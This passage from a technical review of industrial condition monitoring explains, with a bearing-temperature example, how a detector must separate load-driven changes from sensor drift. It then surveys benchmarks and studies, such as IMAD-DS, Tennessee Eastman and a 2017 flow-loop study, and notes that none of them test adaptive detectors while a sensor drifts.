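A monitor in service has to deal with both problems at once. Suppose a bearing thermometer reads 10 °C above the old normal value, of which 6 °C come from a heavier load and 4 °C from a sensor error. A fixed model that ignores the load gives a residual of 10 °C. A model that has adapted to the new readings may give a residual of zero. The correct residual is 4 °C, which requires the model to adjust correctly for the load but not adjust for the sensor error.

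No published benchmark appears to systematically vary both sensor faults and healthy operation. IMAD-DS changes the motor's speed and the background noise, but its anomalies are mechanical. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula, 2025) tests fault detection across six modes of the Tennessee Eastman Process, but its faults are in the process, not the sensors. The sensor fault benchmarks add faults to recordings without controlling how far healthy operation has moved from the training data.

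*On-Line Monitoring to Detect Sensor and Process Degradation under Normal Operational Transients* (2017) comes closest to a full test. It applied kernel regression to a laboratory flow loop whose operating level changed as it would in a power plant that follows demand, and included both sensor and process faults. The study concludes that the method can detect both types of fault during such changes. However, the models had trained on the planned changes, so the study did not test them on unfamiliar healthy operation.

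A few experiments described earlier combined new conditions with sensor faults without separating the two effects: Dahiya and Gupta's tests at new engine speeds, Brandt and colleagues' tests on an unfamiliar racetrack, and the city drive in the engine competition. None tested a detector that adapts while one of its sensors is drifting.
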